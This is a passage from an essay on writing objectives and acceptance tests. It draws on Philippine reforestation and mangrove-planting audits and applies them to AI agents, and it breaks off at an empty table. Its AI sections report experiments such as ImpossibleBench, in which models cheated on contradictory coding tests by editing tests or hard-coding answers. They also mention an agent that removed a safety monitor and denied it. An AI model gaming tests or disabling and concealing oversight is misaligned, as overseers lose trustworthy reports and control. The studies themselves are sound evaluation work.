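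Even if deliberate clearing was rare, the target gave officials no reason to prevent it. An office that cut down ten hectares of old forest and planted ten hectares of mahogany would have reported ten hectares of progress toward the target.

### Setting the quantity last

The Philippine government started with a quantity and attached objectives to it. A client can avoid much of the trouble this caused by setting the objectives first and then deciding the quantities.

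The statement should begin with the outcome, the date it is due, and the people it is for. It helps to describe the outcome without mentioning the work, because "forest on land that is now bare" excludes both a coffee plantation and a forest felled and replanted, while "1.5 million hectares planted" includes them. The date matters because the same site can look like a success after three years and a failure after ten. The client needs to name the beneficiaries because a farmer may want to sell timber from a hillside in ten years, while a town downstream wants the trees to stay and hold the soil.

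The client next writes a short list of things that must not get worse. To find them, the client can ask what an agent might damage or use up to reach the outcome quickly. In the Philippines, existing forest would have been at the top of the list.

After that, each objective needs either a measure or a note that named people will judge it. Inspections cost more than counts and experts disagree, so judgment makes most sense where any simple count would be easy to satisfy in the wrong way. If the client measured biodiversity by the number of native species planted, for instance, a contractor could plant three seedlings of each and fill the rest of the site with mahogany. A botanist who walked the site would notice. If the client can offer neither a measure nor a judge for an objective, it is better to remove it from the list than to let people believe someone is looking after it.

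The Philippine target, rewritten this way, might have begun, "By 2026, land that was bare in 2010 will carry forest that survives without paid care, and the upland families who tend it will be better off than before." It would then have two limits: no site may include land that was forest in 2010, and no family may lose land it already farms without agreeing. The dates and measures are invented, and a forester would no doubt improve on them.

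| Objective | How the government would judge it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental stability | Hectares that were bare in 2010 and now appear as forest on the national map | 2021 and 2026 |
| Biodiversity | Botanists visit a random sample of sites and judge whether native species are spreading by themselves | 2021 and 2026 |
| Poverty | Household income, compared with a survey taken before the first payment | Two years after payments end |
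| Food | Months of the year in which a household runs short, from the same survey | Two years after payments end |
| Climate | Carbon held in living trees; residents and local officials judge whether the site has reduced damage from storms and drought | 2026 |

Coffee and fruit trees would count towards income and food but not towards forest, so the department could still plant them without anyone arguing later about whether that was reforestation.

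The government can work out a sensible number of hectares only at this point. Suppose that its field offices could survey, plant and tend 60,000 hectares of forest trees a year, and that half the planted land would be forest by the final date. In six years they would plant 360,000 hectares and produce 180,000 hectares of forest. To produce 1.5 million hectares of forest, they would have to plant 3 million, which would take 50 years. The government could still choose the larger goal, but it would have to hire more people or allow more time, and it would know this before announcing a goal.

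A promise of 1.5 million hectares may have attracted much more money than a promise of 180,000 would have. The programme's annual budget rose from 1.4 billion pesos in 2011 to about 8.2 billion in 2015. But the larger promise did not keep funding high. By 2019 legislators still doubted that the programme had made a difference, and COA reports that they cut its budget from 5.15 billion pesos to 2.6 billion for that reason. In Agusan del Sur, 24 community groups had already started raising seedlings for contracts that they then did not get.

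### What an AI system can fill in for itself

A client may not need to write so much down for an AI agent if its developer has trained it to act on the purpose behind an instruction.

OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave across all tasks. The company revised it on 29 October 2026 and organised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness to intent is the foundation. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The revised Spec treats instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value, which makes them very good but possibly incomplete evidence of the goal.

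The Spec also limits how far a model should go in guessing what users want. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage that describes two mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally is least useful in the cases its users did not foresee, while one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgment for theirs. The model should therefore point out consequences the user may have overlooked and let the user decide, without treating its prediction of what they would eventually choose as a choice they have already made.

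This suggests a rough test for what to leave out of a written objective. The client can leave a gap to the model if any competent person who knew the client would fill it in the same way. An agent that writes software doesn't need to be told that the program should start when someone opens it. But competent people would have disagreed about how much forest the Philippine government should give up for coffee. Understanding the government's intentions better would not have settled the question, because the government had not decided. An agent could stop and ask, as the Spec recommends in unclear cases, but that works only if someone with the authority to decide is there to reply.

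The list of what must not get worse is worth writing down even for a model that tries to avoid harm. OpenAI's revised Model Spec expands the guidance on controlling and communicating side effects, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI at the same time moved this principle from a level users cannot override to one they can. An agent should still avoid needless damage if nobody mentions the subject. But when it can't reach the goal without some damage, a general principle is unlikely to settle which kind the client would mind most.

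There are also practical reasons for caution. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, notes that a week earlier the company had disclosed that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach a model little about difficult cases. Other developers have begun to publish similar documents, but Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*, find little independent guidance on how to write them. A client can reasonably rely on a model's judgment for the details of a task, but would be unwise to rely on it for the outcome.

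In an invented example, a company wants an AI agent to move its 40-module billing system to a new programming language. "Move all 40 modules and make the tests pass" would be the equivalent of a target of 1.5 million hectares. The company instead writes: "For 36 months after the move, the system will produce fewer than 2 faults per 10,000 invoices, and each change to it will take our programmers 30% fewer hours than it does now." A fault is any error in an invoice that somebody has to correct. Fewer faults would benefit customers, and quicker changes would benefit the programmers who maintain the system. Invoices must not go out later than they do now, and customers' data must stay at least as secure. The company also wants code that a newcomer can understand. It doesn't trust any formula to measure that, so it names two programmers to judge a sample. The statement ends with the 40 modules,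 as the amount of work the company expects the goal to require.

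## Checking that the task is possible and needed before setting a quota

A quota in hectares makes sense only if field offices can find that many hectares where planting will work and where trees would not return by themselves. Mangrove planting shows what can happen when nobody checks this. Mangroves are trees and shrubs that grow between the tides on warm coasts. Each species tolerates only a certain amount of flooding and salt, and where conditions suit them, mangroves often seed themselves.

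### Planting in 13 villages

*Mangrove area and propagule number planting targets produce sub-optimal rehabilitation* (Wodehouse and Rayment, 2019) examined 119 attempts to plant mangroves at 74 sites in 13 villages in Thailand and the Philippines, counting repeat plantings at a site as separate attempts. The National Greening Program paid for all the Philippine planting except at one village, which had held a record-setting event to plant a million mangroves in an hour. Many mangrove seeds sprout on the tree, and most planters pushed these sprouted seeds, called propagules, straight into the ground.

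The researchers walked each site with the resident other villagers considered the best judge of their mangroves. Planters had usually marked each plant with a cane, so at newer sites the researchers could see where plants were missing. Elsewhere they estimated the original number from surviving patches or the size of the planted area. Ten hectares planted at two-metre spacing, for example, would have started with 25,000 plants, so 500 survivors would mean a survival rate of 2%.

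They set aside 22 attempts as too recent to judge. Among the remaining 97, mean survival was 20% and the median was 10%.

| Position on the shore | How often high tide floods it | Attempts | Mean survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mudflat | Every high tide | 31 | 1.4% |
| Middle zone | 20 to 45 times a month | 48 | 30% |
| High zone | Fewer than 20 times a month | 13 | 25% |
| All attempts, including five in the low zone | | 97 | 20% |

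The overall average is slightly too low because the analysis included attempts less than a year old only if 5% or fewer of the plants were alive, on the reasoning that these had already failed. Without those 14 attempts, the average would be about 23%.

### Impossible and unnecessary planting

Wodehouse and Rayment also judged whether each attempt should have taken place. They counted an attempt as needed if wild seedlings were failing to establish themselves at the site but planted ones had a fair chance, because the ground was firm and at a suitable height, the waves were gentle, and no livestock or boats would destroy the plants. Only 16% of the attempts met these criteria. Another 37% were on ground where mangroves would have regrown unaided, and 47% were on ground that will never be mangrove, mainly open mudflats and drainage channels.

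The paper recommends replacing area and planting targets with survival targets. Survival targets would discourage planting on mudflats, but they could encourage unnecessary planting. Mean survival was 26% at sites where wild mangroves were already coming up and 13% where they were not. An office that wanted a good survival rate would therefore have reason to plant among wild seedlings, where planting was least useful. Some villagers planted unnecessarily even without survival targets. They mistook natural gaps in healthy mangrove for damage and replanted them, sometimes after clearing a mix of wild young trees.

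The mudflat planting in the Philippines began with area quotas that the environment department set for its field offices. To fill a quota, an office needed large sites that nobody else claimed, and mudflats usually met both conditions. But mudflats lie lower on the shore than mangroves naturally grow, and their soil stays waterlogged and short of oxygen.

Planters used *Rhizophora*, a group of mangroves that naturally grow in the middle zone, alone in 52% of attempts and with other species in another 13%. Its propagules are easy to collect and handle and need no time in a nursery. Its mean survival rate was 11%, compared with 29% for other middle-zone species, but planters used those only higher up the shore. In the zones that suit it, *Rhizophora* survived about as well as the others. Foresters call the fit between a species and a place's soil, water and climate the *site-species match*.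 A better choice of species would probably have helped little on the mudflats, since nothing the villagers planted there did well.

In Thailand, the national targets specified numbers of propagules rather than hectares. Field offices also received extra orders, such as one to plant 840,000 propagules to celebrate a national event. Only 7 of the 75 Thai attempts were on mudflats, compared with 29 of the 44 Philippine ones, and mean survival was 26% in Thailand and 11% in the Philippines. These figures are consistent with area quotas driving planting onto mudflats. But some Thai offices were recovering former mangrove land from illegal fish ponds, which gave them better ground to plant. The study did not compare similar offices with and without quotas, so the quota explanation rests on fieldwork and on other researchers' reports of the same pattern.

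When mangroves planted on a mudflat survive, they replace open mud where shorebirds feed and local people gather food to eat and sell. *A Review Of Mangrove Planting* (Watling, 2021) gives draft guidelines for Fiji that restrict planting to places where mangroves naturally grow, because planting elsewhere may destroy seagrass beds and foraging grounds. A mudflat project judged by its survival rate may therefore count as a success even though it destroyed a feeding ground.

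The figures of 47%, 37% and 16% depend on the assessors, who gave all their criteria equal weight and made an overall judgment of each site. Villagers had left only two sites to regrow unaided, so there was little direct evidence of how the 37% would have fared without planting. The researchers also chose villages with substantial mangroves nearby, where wild seed is plentiful, so the share of unnecessary planting may be lower on barer coasts.

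Survival in this study means only that young plants had established. *When nature needs a helping hand*, a paper on how much people should intervene in mangrove recovery, notes that restoration may still produce forests of poor structure or low diversity. But planting on suitable ground can work very well. Conservation Evidence's *Directly plant trees/shrubs* rates planting in salty wetlands as beneficial overall, based on 47 studies. It cites a 1977 review of mangrove planting in Florida in which survival ranged from zero to 100%, and reached 85–90% after one to four years at sheltered coastal sites.

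### Four questions to ask before work starts

A client can avoid much of this waste by finding out why the thing it wants is missing. If mangroves are absent because a road blocks the tide, a pipe under the road may do more good than planting seedlings. Only about a quarter of the attempts in the middle and high zones were on ground with good tidal flow. Survival there averaged 40%, compared with 25% where the flow was poor. Yet the researchers found no sign that anyone had tried to improve the flow. Abandoned fish ponds, which cover an estimated 250,000 hectares in Indonesia alone, often occupy former mangrove land. Letting the tide back in may be enough to restore the mangroves if wild seed can reach the ponds.

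The client should also ask whether the forest will recover unaided. Wild seedlings are a good sign, but Wodehouse and Rayment warn that seedlings also appear in drainage channels that have stopped working, where more trees would make the blockage worse. If there is no hurry, the client can fence off part of the site, leave it for a year or two and see what grows. Foresters call this *natural regeneration*. It costs little, and each species tends to come up where it can survive.

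The people who use a site are the best source on what planting would displace. A forester may think a mudflat is unused when a family earns its income from shellfish there, and a satellite map is unlikely to show this.

If planting still seems sensible, a small trial can show whether the plants will live. A hundred hectares at two-metre spacing takes 250,000 seedlings, but 50 are enough to detect a hopeless site. At the average survival rates in the study, about 15 of the 50 would survive in the middle zone and one or none on a mudflat. The planter should scatter them across the site, since 50 seedlings in one corner could all die in the same storm. A year is probably long enough to wait, because mean survival was 24% in attempts one to two years old and 23% in older ones, which suggests that most deaths happen in the first year. The trial can rule out a site before the client pays for the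 full planting, though it can't show whether a forest will grow.

### Paying for the answer "do not plant"

These checks achieve little if people are worse off for giving an unwelcome answer. The Philippine officials who said they had warned their central office about capacity still had to meet their quotas.

Suppose a client pays a contractor 100 to plant a hectare, and the work costs the contractor 80. If the contractor advises against planting, it loses a profit of 20. The client can remove that penalty by paying for the survey whatever its result and adding a bonus of 20 for each hectare that the contractor rightly advises leaving alone. The client still saves 80 on each of those hectares. A smaller bonus would leave the contractor with a reason to plant on mud, and a larger one would give it a reason to find fault with good ground. Overpaying any one kind of work causes the same problem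 in the multitask model.

For a salaried office, the equivalent is to subtract the rejected hectares from its quota without cutting its staff budget. Adding those hectares to another site's quota would only shift the pressure to that site.

An agent that can decline without penalty may decline work that is merely difficult. The client can guard against this by asking for a reason and sending a second forester to check a random sample of rejected sites. The client can also include a few sites that experts already know are unsuitable, since an office that approves all of them probably isn't checking.

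### Coding tasks with no honest solution

AI developers can deliberately give a model impossible tasks to see what it does. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written instructions. One task is to count certain whole numbers in a range. The correct count for one example is 2, but the altered test requires 3. A program that follows the instructions must fail this test, so a model can pass it only by cheating.

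They altered the tests in two ways. In *one-off* tasks they changed a single expected answer, as in the counting example. In *conflicting* tasks they added a requirement that contradicted an existing one, so no consistent program could satisfy both. They made both versions of 103 self-contained programming problems and 349 repairs to real open-source software. For the repairs, they confirmed that the known correct repair and the untouched program both failed the altered tests.

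Models were instructed not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if they found a faulty one. OpenAI's GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the one-off software repairs and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off self-contained problems. Some models edited the tests. Others wrote code that recognised the test and returned the answer needed to pass or, in one case, an object that evaluated as equal to any text compared with it.

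Later users found a flaw in the software-repair figures. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) leaves out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file. A broken file gives a model an innocent reason to edit it, but also makes the test harder to pass by other means, so the flaw could have raised or lowered the published rates.

In the standard set-up, a model that failed the tests received the results and another chance to submit, even though its instructions were to stop. Zhong and colleagues then let models that found an error in the task end the run at once by submitting a fixed phrase asking for human intervention. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting software repairs fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's from 49% to 12%. The option had much less effect on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Success on the original, solvable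 tasks fell only slightly.

### How newer models respond

In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) ran a similar experiment on seven newer models. They wrote 20 small tasks, each with five tests, one of which contradicted the instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions and leave the test file alone, and said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. Each model did every task six times, under varying pressure and with or without a warning that a human auditor would review its changes.

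| Model | Runs with cheating, out of 120 | Cheating runs in which the model clearly explained the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 | 23 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 83 | 70 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 | 19 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 120 | 0 |

The two Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 runs. The other models usually noticed it too. In 97% of the cheating runs, the model's reasoning mentioned the conflict, so most of these failures came after the model found the task was impossible. Kimi K3 cheated as often as Qwen3.7-Plus but usually told the user, which at least lets the user correct the test.

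"Cheating" may be too harsh a word here, because the models had two conflicting instructions and nobody had told them which took priority. Ozer and Nti tested this by adding guidance that the specification takes priority, that the model should leave a contradictory test failing, and that "reporting such a conflict is an acceptable outcome". In 280 further runs across all seven models, no model cheated, and in 279 the model reported the conflict. Under matching conditions without the guidance, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of runs. The guidance set a priority, forbade the cheat and permitted the report all at once, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most. It also named the exact conflict that the researchers had planted, and a client will rarely know in advance where its own instructions conflict.

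An instruction that states what will be accepted can do harm. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to cheat. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions left this out. The added sentence accurately described the acceptance test, much as a quota accurately describes what an office must deliver.

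A model that behaves well may still not tell its client about a problem. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) tested three models on seven of the conflicting software repairs. None of them edited a protected test when no message suggested that others had broken the rule or that the model might do so. But Claude Fable 5.1 referred the problem to a human in all 13 runs with Zhang's own detailed instructions and in none of the 7 runs with wording from ImpossibleBench, which told it to stop, although it could have called for a human in both cases. The study is small, and it counted only edits to the tests, so its result can't be compared with the cheating rates in the other experiments. It suggests that a client should say whom to tell, as well as when to stop.

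These experiments all measure how a model responds to a contradiction it can find by reading the files. A planter on a mudflat may need a tide table and some knowledge of mangroves to see that anything is wrong. The results are therefore better evidence about whether AI systems will admit that a task is impossible than about whether they can discover that it is. The experiments also don't cover unnecessary work, which made up more than a third of the mangrove planting.

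The same principle could apply in training. If a grader rewards only passing tests, honestly reporting that a task is impossible scores no better than failing it. A developer could instead include some tasks it knows are impossible and give 1 point for completing a possible task or reporting an impossible one. False alarms and "passing" an impossible task would earn nothing, since rewarding every report would teach the system to report every task as impossible. If the evidence suggests a task is 70% likely to be impossible, reporting it scores 0.7 on average and attempting it scores at most 0.3. If the likelihood is only 10%, attempting it is usually better.

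In the invented billing example, the company tells the AI agent before it starts that a well-supported "leave as is" will count the same as a finished module. The agent first moves 4 of the 40 modules in a separate copy of the system, chosen to differ in size and in how often programmers change them. It runs last year's invoices through the old and new versions and records the faults and the hours needed to make a typical change. The trial shows that moving a module saves time only if programmers change it at least twice a year, and that each move introduces a few faults that somebody has to find. The agent then reviews the other 36 modules and marks 4 "leave as is". Two have had no faults or changes in six years, one will close in eight months when the company drops an old tariff, and one connects to a bank that accepts only the existing program. A programmer checks the reasons and agrees,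 so the company reduces the job from 40 modules to 36.

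## Writing an acceptance test: what planting contracts counted, when and by whom

The National Greening Program's headline target was a number of hectares, but the contracts under which community groups did the planting required at least 85% of the seedlings to be alive after three years. That is a high pass mark, since about a third of the trees at the Asian sites that Banin and colleagues studied had died by the third year. The Philippine environment department nevertheless certified at least 940 sites planted in the programme's first five years, and by 2018 survival on them averaged little more than half.

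### What the contracts paid for

A group signed one contract to prepare and plant a site, then three one-year contracts to maintain and protect it. COA reproduces the standard payment schedule for the maintenance contracts.

| When the department paid | Share as printed |
|---|---|
| After the group had raised a quarter of the seedlings the site needed | 15% |
| After 70% of the weeding, clearing and replanting | 50% |
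| After a further 30% of that work | 40% |
| After all the work, with 85% of the seedlings alive | 10% |

The shares add up to 115%, perhaps because the opening payment is an advance that the department later recovers, so they are only a rough guide. Most of the money was clearly paid for work done, whether or not the trees survived. This was reasonable up to a point, since upland farmers can't wait three years for their wages. But maintenance contracts took only about 24% of the programme's budget between 2011 and 2019. If a tenth of that depended on survival, the share of the whole budget that did was roughly 2%. Seedling production took about 34%, and its suppliers received most of their fee on delivery.

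The auditors also describe a much stricter rule, under which a group that fell short of 85% survival could not legally receive its maintenance pay. This rule conflicts with the payment schedule, which releases most of the pay before the survival condition applies. A group deciding how many days to spend weeding would have needed to know which rule its field office followed.

### Survival after the certificates

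At the end of the third year, the department issued a certificate giving the site's survival rate, with photographs from the first and third years. The department's forest bureau rechecked some certified sites in 2018, and COA analysed those on land where no group held a long-term agreement.

| Year planted | Sites | Hectares | Average survival in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 203 | 1,537 | 58% |
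| 2012 | 291 | 2,078 | 59% |
| 2013 | 295 | 3,343 | 54% |
| 2014 | 87 | 3,627 | 53% |
| 2015 | 64 | 3,247 | 37% |

COA's overall average of 52% gives each planting year equal weight. Weighting by area produces 51%, and weighting by the number of sites produces 55%.

The auditors' explanation is that care stopped when the contracts ended. Groups with a 25-year agreement kept their sites, but 48% of the roughly 1.05 million hectares planted between 2013 and 2016 had no such agreement. Sites without one went back to the department until a new manager won the right to run them. In the meantime, each forest ranger watched over about 3,000 hectares, and cogon, a tall wild grass, smothers young trees if nobody cuts it. But in Agusan del Sur, groups that expected to sell timber kept tending their trees without pay.

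This probably explains much of the loss, but it doesn't easily explain what happened at the sites planted in 2015. Their three years ended around the end of 2017. If 85% of their seedlings were alive then, more than half of the living trees died within about a year, whereas the 2011 sites lost about a third of theirs in five years. Two typhoons struck northern Luzon in 2018 and may have killed many. Some of these sites may also never have had 85% alive. The audit can't settle this, because COA inferred the starting figure from the existence of the certificates and had no comparable figures for sites that still had caretakers.

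Land-cover maps show mixed results for the programme. Bonzo, Constantaras and Lun (2025), in *National Greenwashing Program*, report that over a third of its land was still barren in 2020. In OpinYon's *178,425 hectares reforested in EV*, the forester Julie Cruzada points to former grassland in the Eastern Visayas that the 2020 data show as forest. A programme this large can include both outcomes, and a map may miss trees only a few years old.

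A site can also pass an honest inspection and later lose its trees. In a separate Philippine project, funded with Japanese help, an outside team reported 88.6% survival on a 100-hectare site in April 2024. Government auditors later found a vegetable plantation there, according to Manila Bulletin's *COA slams DENR's 'mismanaged' Forestland Management Project* (2026). They thought the farmers' association might have converted the land after the inspection. The project closed in July 2024, and officials said they had done little monitoring since.

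### Replanting before the count

The maintenance contracts required each group to raise spare seedlings and replace any planted ones that died. When the spares ran out, field officials looked for free seedlings. One region made all its environment staff grow them in their backyards. Other regions asked licence applicants to supply some.

Replanting changes what a survival rate means. Suppose a contract covers 1,000 planting places, 60% of every batch survives, and the group replants the gaps twice.

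| Batch | Seedlings planted | Survivors | Places filled so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original planting | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| First refill | 400 | 240 | 840 |
| Second refill | 160 | 96 | 936 |
| Total | 1,560 | 936 | 936 |

If 60% of each batch of seedlings survives and a group replaces the dead ones twice, an inspector who divides living trees by planting places gets 93.6%, a comfortable pass. Dividing by all the seedlings used gives 60%. With the same two replacements, a group can have living trees in 85% of places even if only 47% of each batch survives, because 1 − 0.53³ is about 0.85.

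COA writes that officers checked whether 85% of "the seedlings planted" had survived, but that wording leaves unclear whether replacements for dead seedlings counted as planted. In a 2001 validation guide, DENR, the environment department, told inspectors to divide the number of living seedlings in a strip of ground by the number expected there from the planting distance, so replacements didn't add to the number planted. If field offices still calculated survival that way, some certified sites may have lost far more seedlings than their certificates suggest. And if the forest bureau used a different denominator in 2018, part of the apparent decline since certification would come from the change in method.

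Refilling gaps is ordinary good forestry, and a client who wants a full stand may be content with 936 trees. But the client has paid for 560 extra seedlings and may not realise that four in ten seedlings die on the site, which would be useful to know before planting the neighbouring hillside.

The date of the count matters even more. If the inspector in the example arrives a week after the second refill, all 1,000 places will hold a living seedling and the site will score 100%. In Canada, the Government of Manitoba's *Forest Renewal Assessment Manual* guards against this on land replanted after logging by requiring at least 12 months between filling gaps on a poorly stocked site and assessing it. Assessors must also wait 24 months after treatments such as herbicide. They assess softwood sites 8 to 14 years after the harvest and hardwood sites 3 to 7 years after.

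The environment department reported that 85% of the 550,000 seedlings planted in the Ilocos region in 2024 had survived, according to The Philippine Herald's *85% Of 550K Tree Seedlings In Ilocos Survive Under 2024 Greening Push*. The contract's pass mark is also exactly 85%. The reported figure could be the real result, a rounded one, or the point at which groups stopped replacing dead seedlings. To tell which, a reader would need to know how many seedlings were used, including replacements.

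### How many trees to count

Nobody can count every tree in a national programme, so inspectors take samples. Their margin of error depends heavily on how they spread the sample over the site. For a 95% confidence level it is approximately

margin = 1.96 × √[ p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (m − 1)ρ) ]

where p is the survival rate, n is the number of trees in the sample and m is the number of trees in each plot. The last symbol, ρ, is the correlation within plots. It is 0 if a tree's neighbours reveal nothing about its own chances, and 1 if the trees in a plot always live or die together. Real plantations lie in between, since a fire or a herd of goats kills trees in patches.

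If an inspector picks 200 trees separately and finds 85% alive, m is 1 and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15/200), or about 5 percentage points. If the inspector instead counts ten plots of 20 trees to save walking, and ρ is 0.3, the term in the inner brackets becomes 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 and the margin grows to about 13 points. The 200 trees then give an estimate only about as precise as 30 trees picked separately would. The true margin is slightly wider, because 1.96 is too small a multiplier for only ten plots.

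With a pass mark of 85%, about one in ten sites with a true survival rate of 75% would pass, and nearly one in five with a true rate of 90% would fail. If the inspector instead counted 40 plots of five trees, the total would still be 200 but the margin would be about 7 points. The value of 0.3 is invented, and a client should estimate its own from earlier counts.

The formula also assumes that the plots are placed at random. An inspector who stays near the road learns only about the trees there, however many he counts. Manitoba's assessors spread their plots evenly over the whole area for this reason.

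A random sample can't include sites that are missing from the list. The Philippine environment department reported 1,998,148 hectares planted from 2011 to 2018, but the Commission on Audit found only 1,566,489 in the department's mapping database. Of the 94,996 sites in the database, 3,219 had an area of zero and 29 had a negative area. In Isabela province, officials went to check a site and found no trees on it. They learned at a later workshop that the neighbouring region had claimed the same land.

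### The people who did the counting

The department's provincial offices approved payments based on reports from their inspection committees. The committees relied on *extension officers*, who visited each site, checked survival and took geotagged photographs. The department hired these officers, usually foresters or environmental science graduates, on six-month contracts. It had 526 officers in 2012, with an average of 736 hectares each, and 2,321 in 2015, with an average of 443 hectares each. COA's text presents these averages as numbers of sites, but its table calculates them as hectares per officer.

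The department's standard was 500 hectares per officer until 2019, when it was cut to 300. At 500 seedlings per hectare, the lower of the densities COA mentions, an officer with 500 hectares was responsible for 250,000 seedlings. Counting them at ten seconds each would take 87 eight-hour days, not including walking, and some sites were a two-day trek away. The work was also dangerous. Twenty-three officers had died on duty and 89 had been injured by September 2017.

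A photograph with coordinates proves that somebody stood at that spot, and it helps a later evaluator find the site. It is poor evidence of a survival rate, because the photographer chooses where to point the camera.

The officers also had reasons to be lenient. They trained the groups, advised them on raising seedlings and helped survey the land. An officer who failed a site was criticising work she had helped plan, delaying the pay of people she would have to keep working with, and worsening her employer's figures. COA blames the unreliable data on terrain and workload rather than dishonesty, and that may well be right. Still, a client shouldn't rely on a test that is accurate only if overworked officers act against their own interests.

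One private donor, the Philippine conglomerate Aboitiz, had paid for planting at 20 sites in 2015, and the department inspected eight of them at the group's request. Three had at least 85% survival, four ranged from 6% to 80%, and one had no figure. The inspectors blamed bad spacing, weeds, fire and a lack of maintenance. Eight sites are too few to say much about the programme, but survival varied widely among them, which a list of passes would not show.

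The department planned an independent check on its own sites and held back the last 10% of a group's fee until an outside evaluator confirmed 85% survival. When COA reported in December 2019, nearly nine years after the programme began, no evaluator had finished. Few organisations wanted the work, and those that took it on struggled to reach the sites. A consultancy in the Eastern Visayas had completed 16% of its task by August 2019. Elsewhere, universities and charities were still in the field or had yet to hand in final reports.

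Meanwhile, the groups went without the money. The department had 8.2 billion pesos in unpaid commitments, more than the programme's budget in any single year, and COA names the withheld 10% as one possible reason. While nobody carried out the test, a group that had kept 95% of its trees alive was no better off than one that had kept 50%, so the retained fee was a pay cut that gave no one a reason to look after trees.

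The rules have since become more detailed. An order from DENR (2023) directs outside evaluators to supply photographs with coordinates for every site and to record tree spacing, species diversity, pests, and any replanting after the contract ended. Recording later replanting separately should make the survival figures easier to interpret. The Forest Management Bureau's *Workshop on Data Capture Forms for DAO 2023-09* describes staff working on the inspection forms and the use of drones in November 2023. But in February 2026 the bureau was still discussing how to correct lapses that COA had found in a newer audit, according to its *National Greening Program (NGP) Regional Coordinators' Consultation*.

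### Whether survival is the right thing to count

Some campaigns are replacing planting totals with tree survival in their publicity. Kenya's drive to grow 15 billion trees now puts survival first, as Njaaga reports in *Tree survival takes focus as PS Mugambi projects Sh450bn will reach communities*. Some planters think this change is a mistake.

Plant-for-the-Planet's *Why Survival Rates Are Not an End-All-Be-All for Trees* (2025) objects to judging planting by survival rates alone. The organisation plants more than 40 species at its site in Yucatán, Mexico, some of which survive at a rate of 80% and others at barely 10%. It could raise its average by planting only the hardy species, but it argues that the weaker ones attract the pollinators and seed-carrying animals that a recovering forest needs. Its example is *Caesalpinia vesicaria*, a tree whose yellow flowers feed bees in the dry season.

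The objection is sound when the test uses a single survival rate for a whole site. Suppose a contractor plants 800 seedlings of hardy species, of which 80% live, and 200 of a rare species, of which 10% live. Overall, 660 trees survive, or 66%. If the pass mark is 75%, the contractor fails but can pass next time by planting only hardy species, which would leave the forest with fewer species.

The client still has reason to count survivors. A tree must survive until it flowers to feed bees, so survival matters more for a rare species that the forest depends on. A seedling that dies in its first dry season may add a little to the soil, but that is a small benefit for the money spent raising it. Plant-for-the-Planet publishes survival rates as low as zero, which is more candid than most planters are, but it gives no measurements of how much its weaker species have helped the site recover. A careless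 organisation could excuse any number of dead trees by claiming that they helped the site recover.

A client can answer the objection by setting a minimum number of living trees for each species. In the example, the contract could ask for 600 living trees of the hardy species and 20 of the rare one. A contractor who expects 10% of the rare seedlings to survive would plant 200. One who could raise survival to 50% with shade and watering would need to plant only 40, so the contract rewards better care without penalizing the contractor for planting a difficult species. The client should write the expected survival rate for each species into the contract before planting starts, when nobody has a bad result to explain.

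Wild seedlings need to be counted separately from planted trees. TerraMatch's *Sub-protocol 4*, a monitoring guide for restoration projects, has one measure for the survival of planted trees after five years, another for trees that regenerate naturally, and a third that adds the two together. If a client had only the combined figure, a contractor could take credit for trees that would have come up anyway. If the client had only the survival rate, a site where wild trees had replaced dead planted ones would look like a failure.

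A survival rate also means little without the age of the trees. Indian law requires new planting when a project takes over forest land, and survival at such plantings in Assam is between 45% and 90%, according to official records. The Sentinel's *Assam* (2026) calls this poor and compares it with 90% to 100% in Chandigarh. But the Assam trees were planted over a five-year period, and the article doesn't give the trees' ages, the sample or the inspector for either place. A two-year-old plantation in Chandigarh could easily have a higher survival rate than a six-year-old one in Assam that was doing better for its age.

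Scientific papers have similar gaps. *Quantifying the Reporting, Coverage and Consistency of Key Indicators* examined 123 published cases of mangrove restoration. It found that 82% included ecological monitoring but only 32% described the site before restoration, and that there was no common format for reporting results.

### What to put in the clause

Deciding what happens after a failed inspection is harder than defining survival. Fire destroyed more than 50,000 hectares of the Philippine plantings. After the 2018 typhoons, one field office in Isabela found average survival of between 20% and 56%, depending on the year and plot. If the client withholds payment after every loss, poor farmers bear the financial risk of bad weather. But groups have little financial reason to weed if the client excuses every loss they blame on a storm. A reasonable compromise is to compare the site with others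 hit by the same storm, and to pay for replanting if the group did no worse than its neighbours.

Replanting also takes money. One cooperative in Isabela had savings from selling seedlings and could replant after the typhoons. A group without savings may be unable to replant, even if its contract requires it.

The contract also has to run long enough to test whether the trees can survive without care. The Philippine groups asked for five years because they thought the trees could survive alone by then, and COA reports that the department agreed to this from 2019. Yet OpinYon describes a plan for the Eastern Visayas, where planting ended in December 2025, to maintain the trees only until 2028.

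An acceptance clause for a site of ordinary size might settle the following points. The figures are invented.

| Point to settle | Possible clause |
|---|---|
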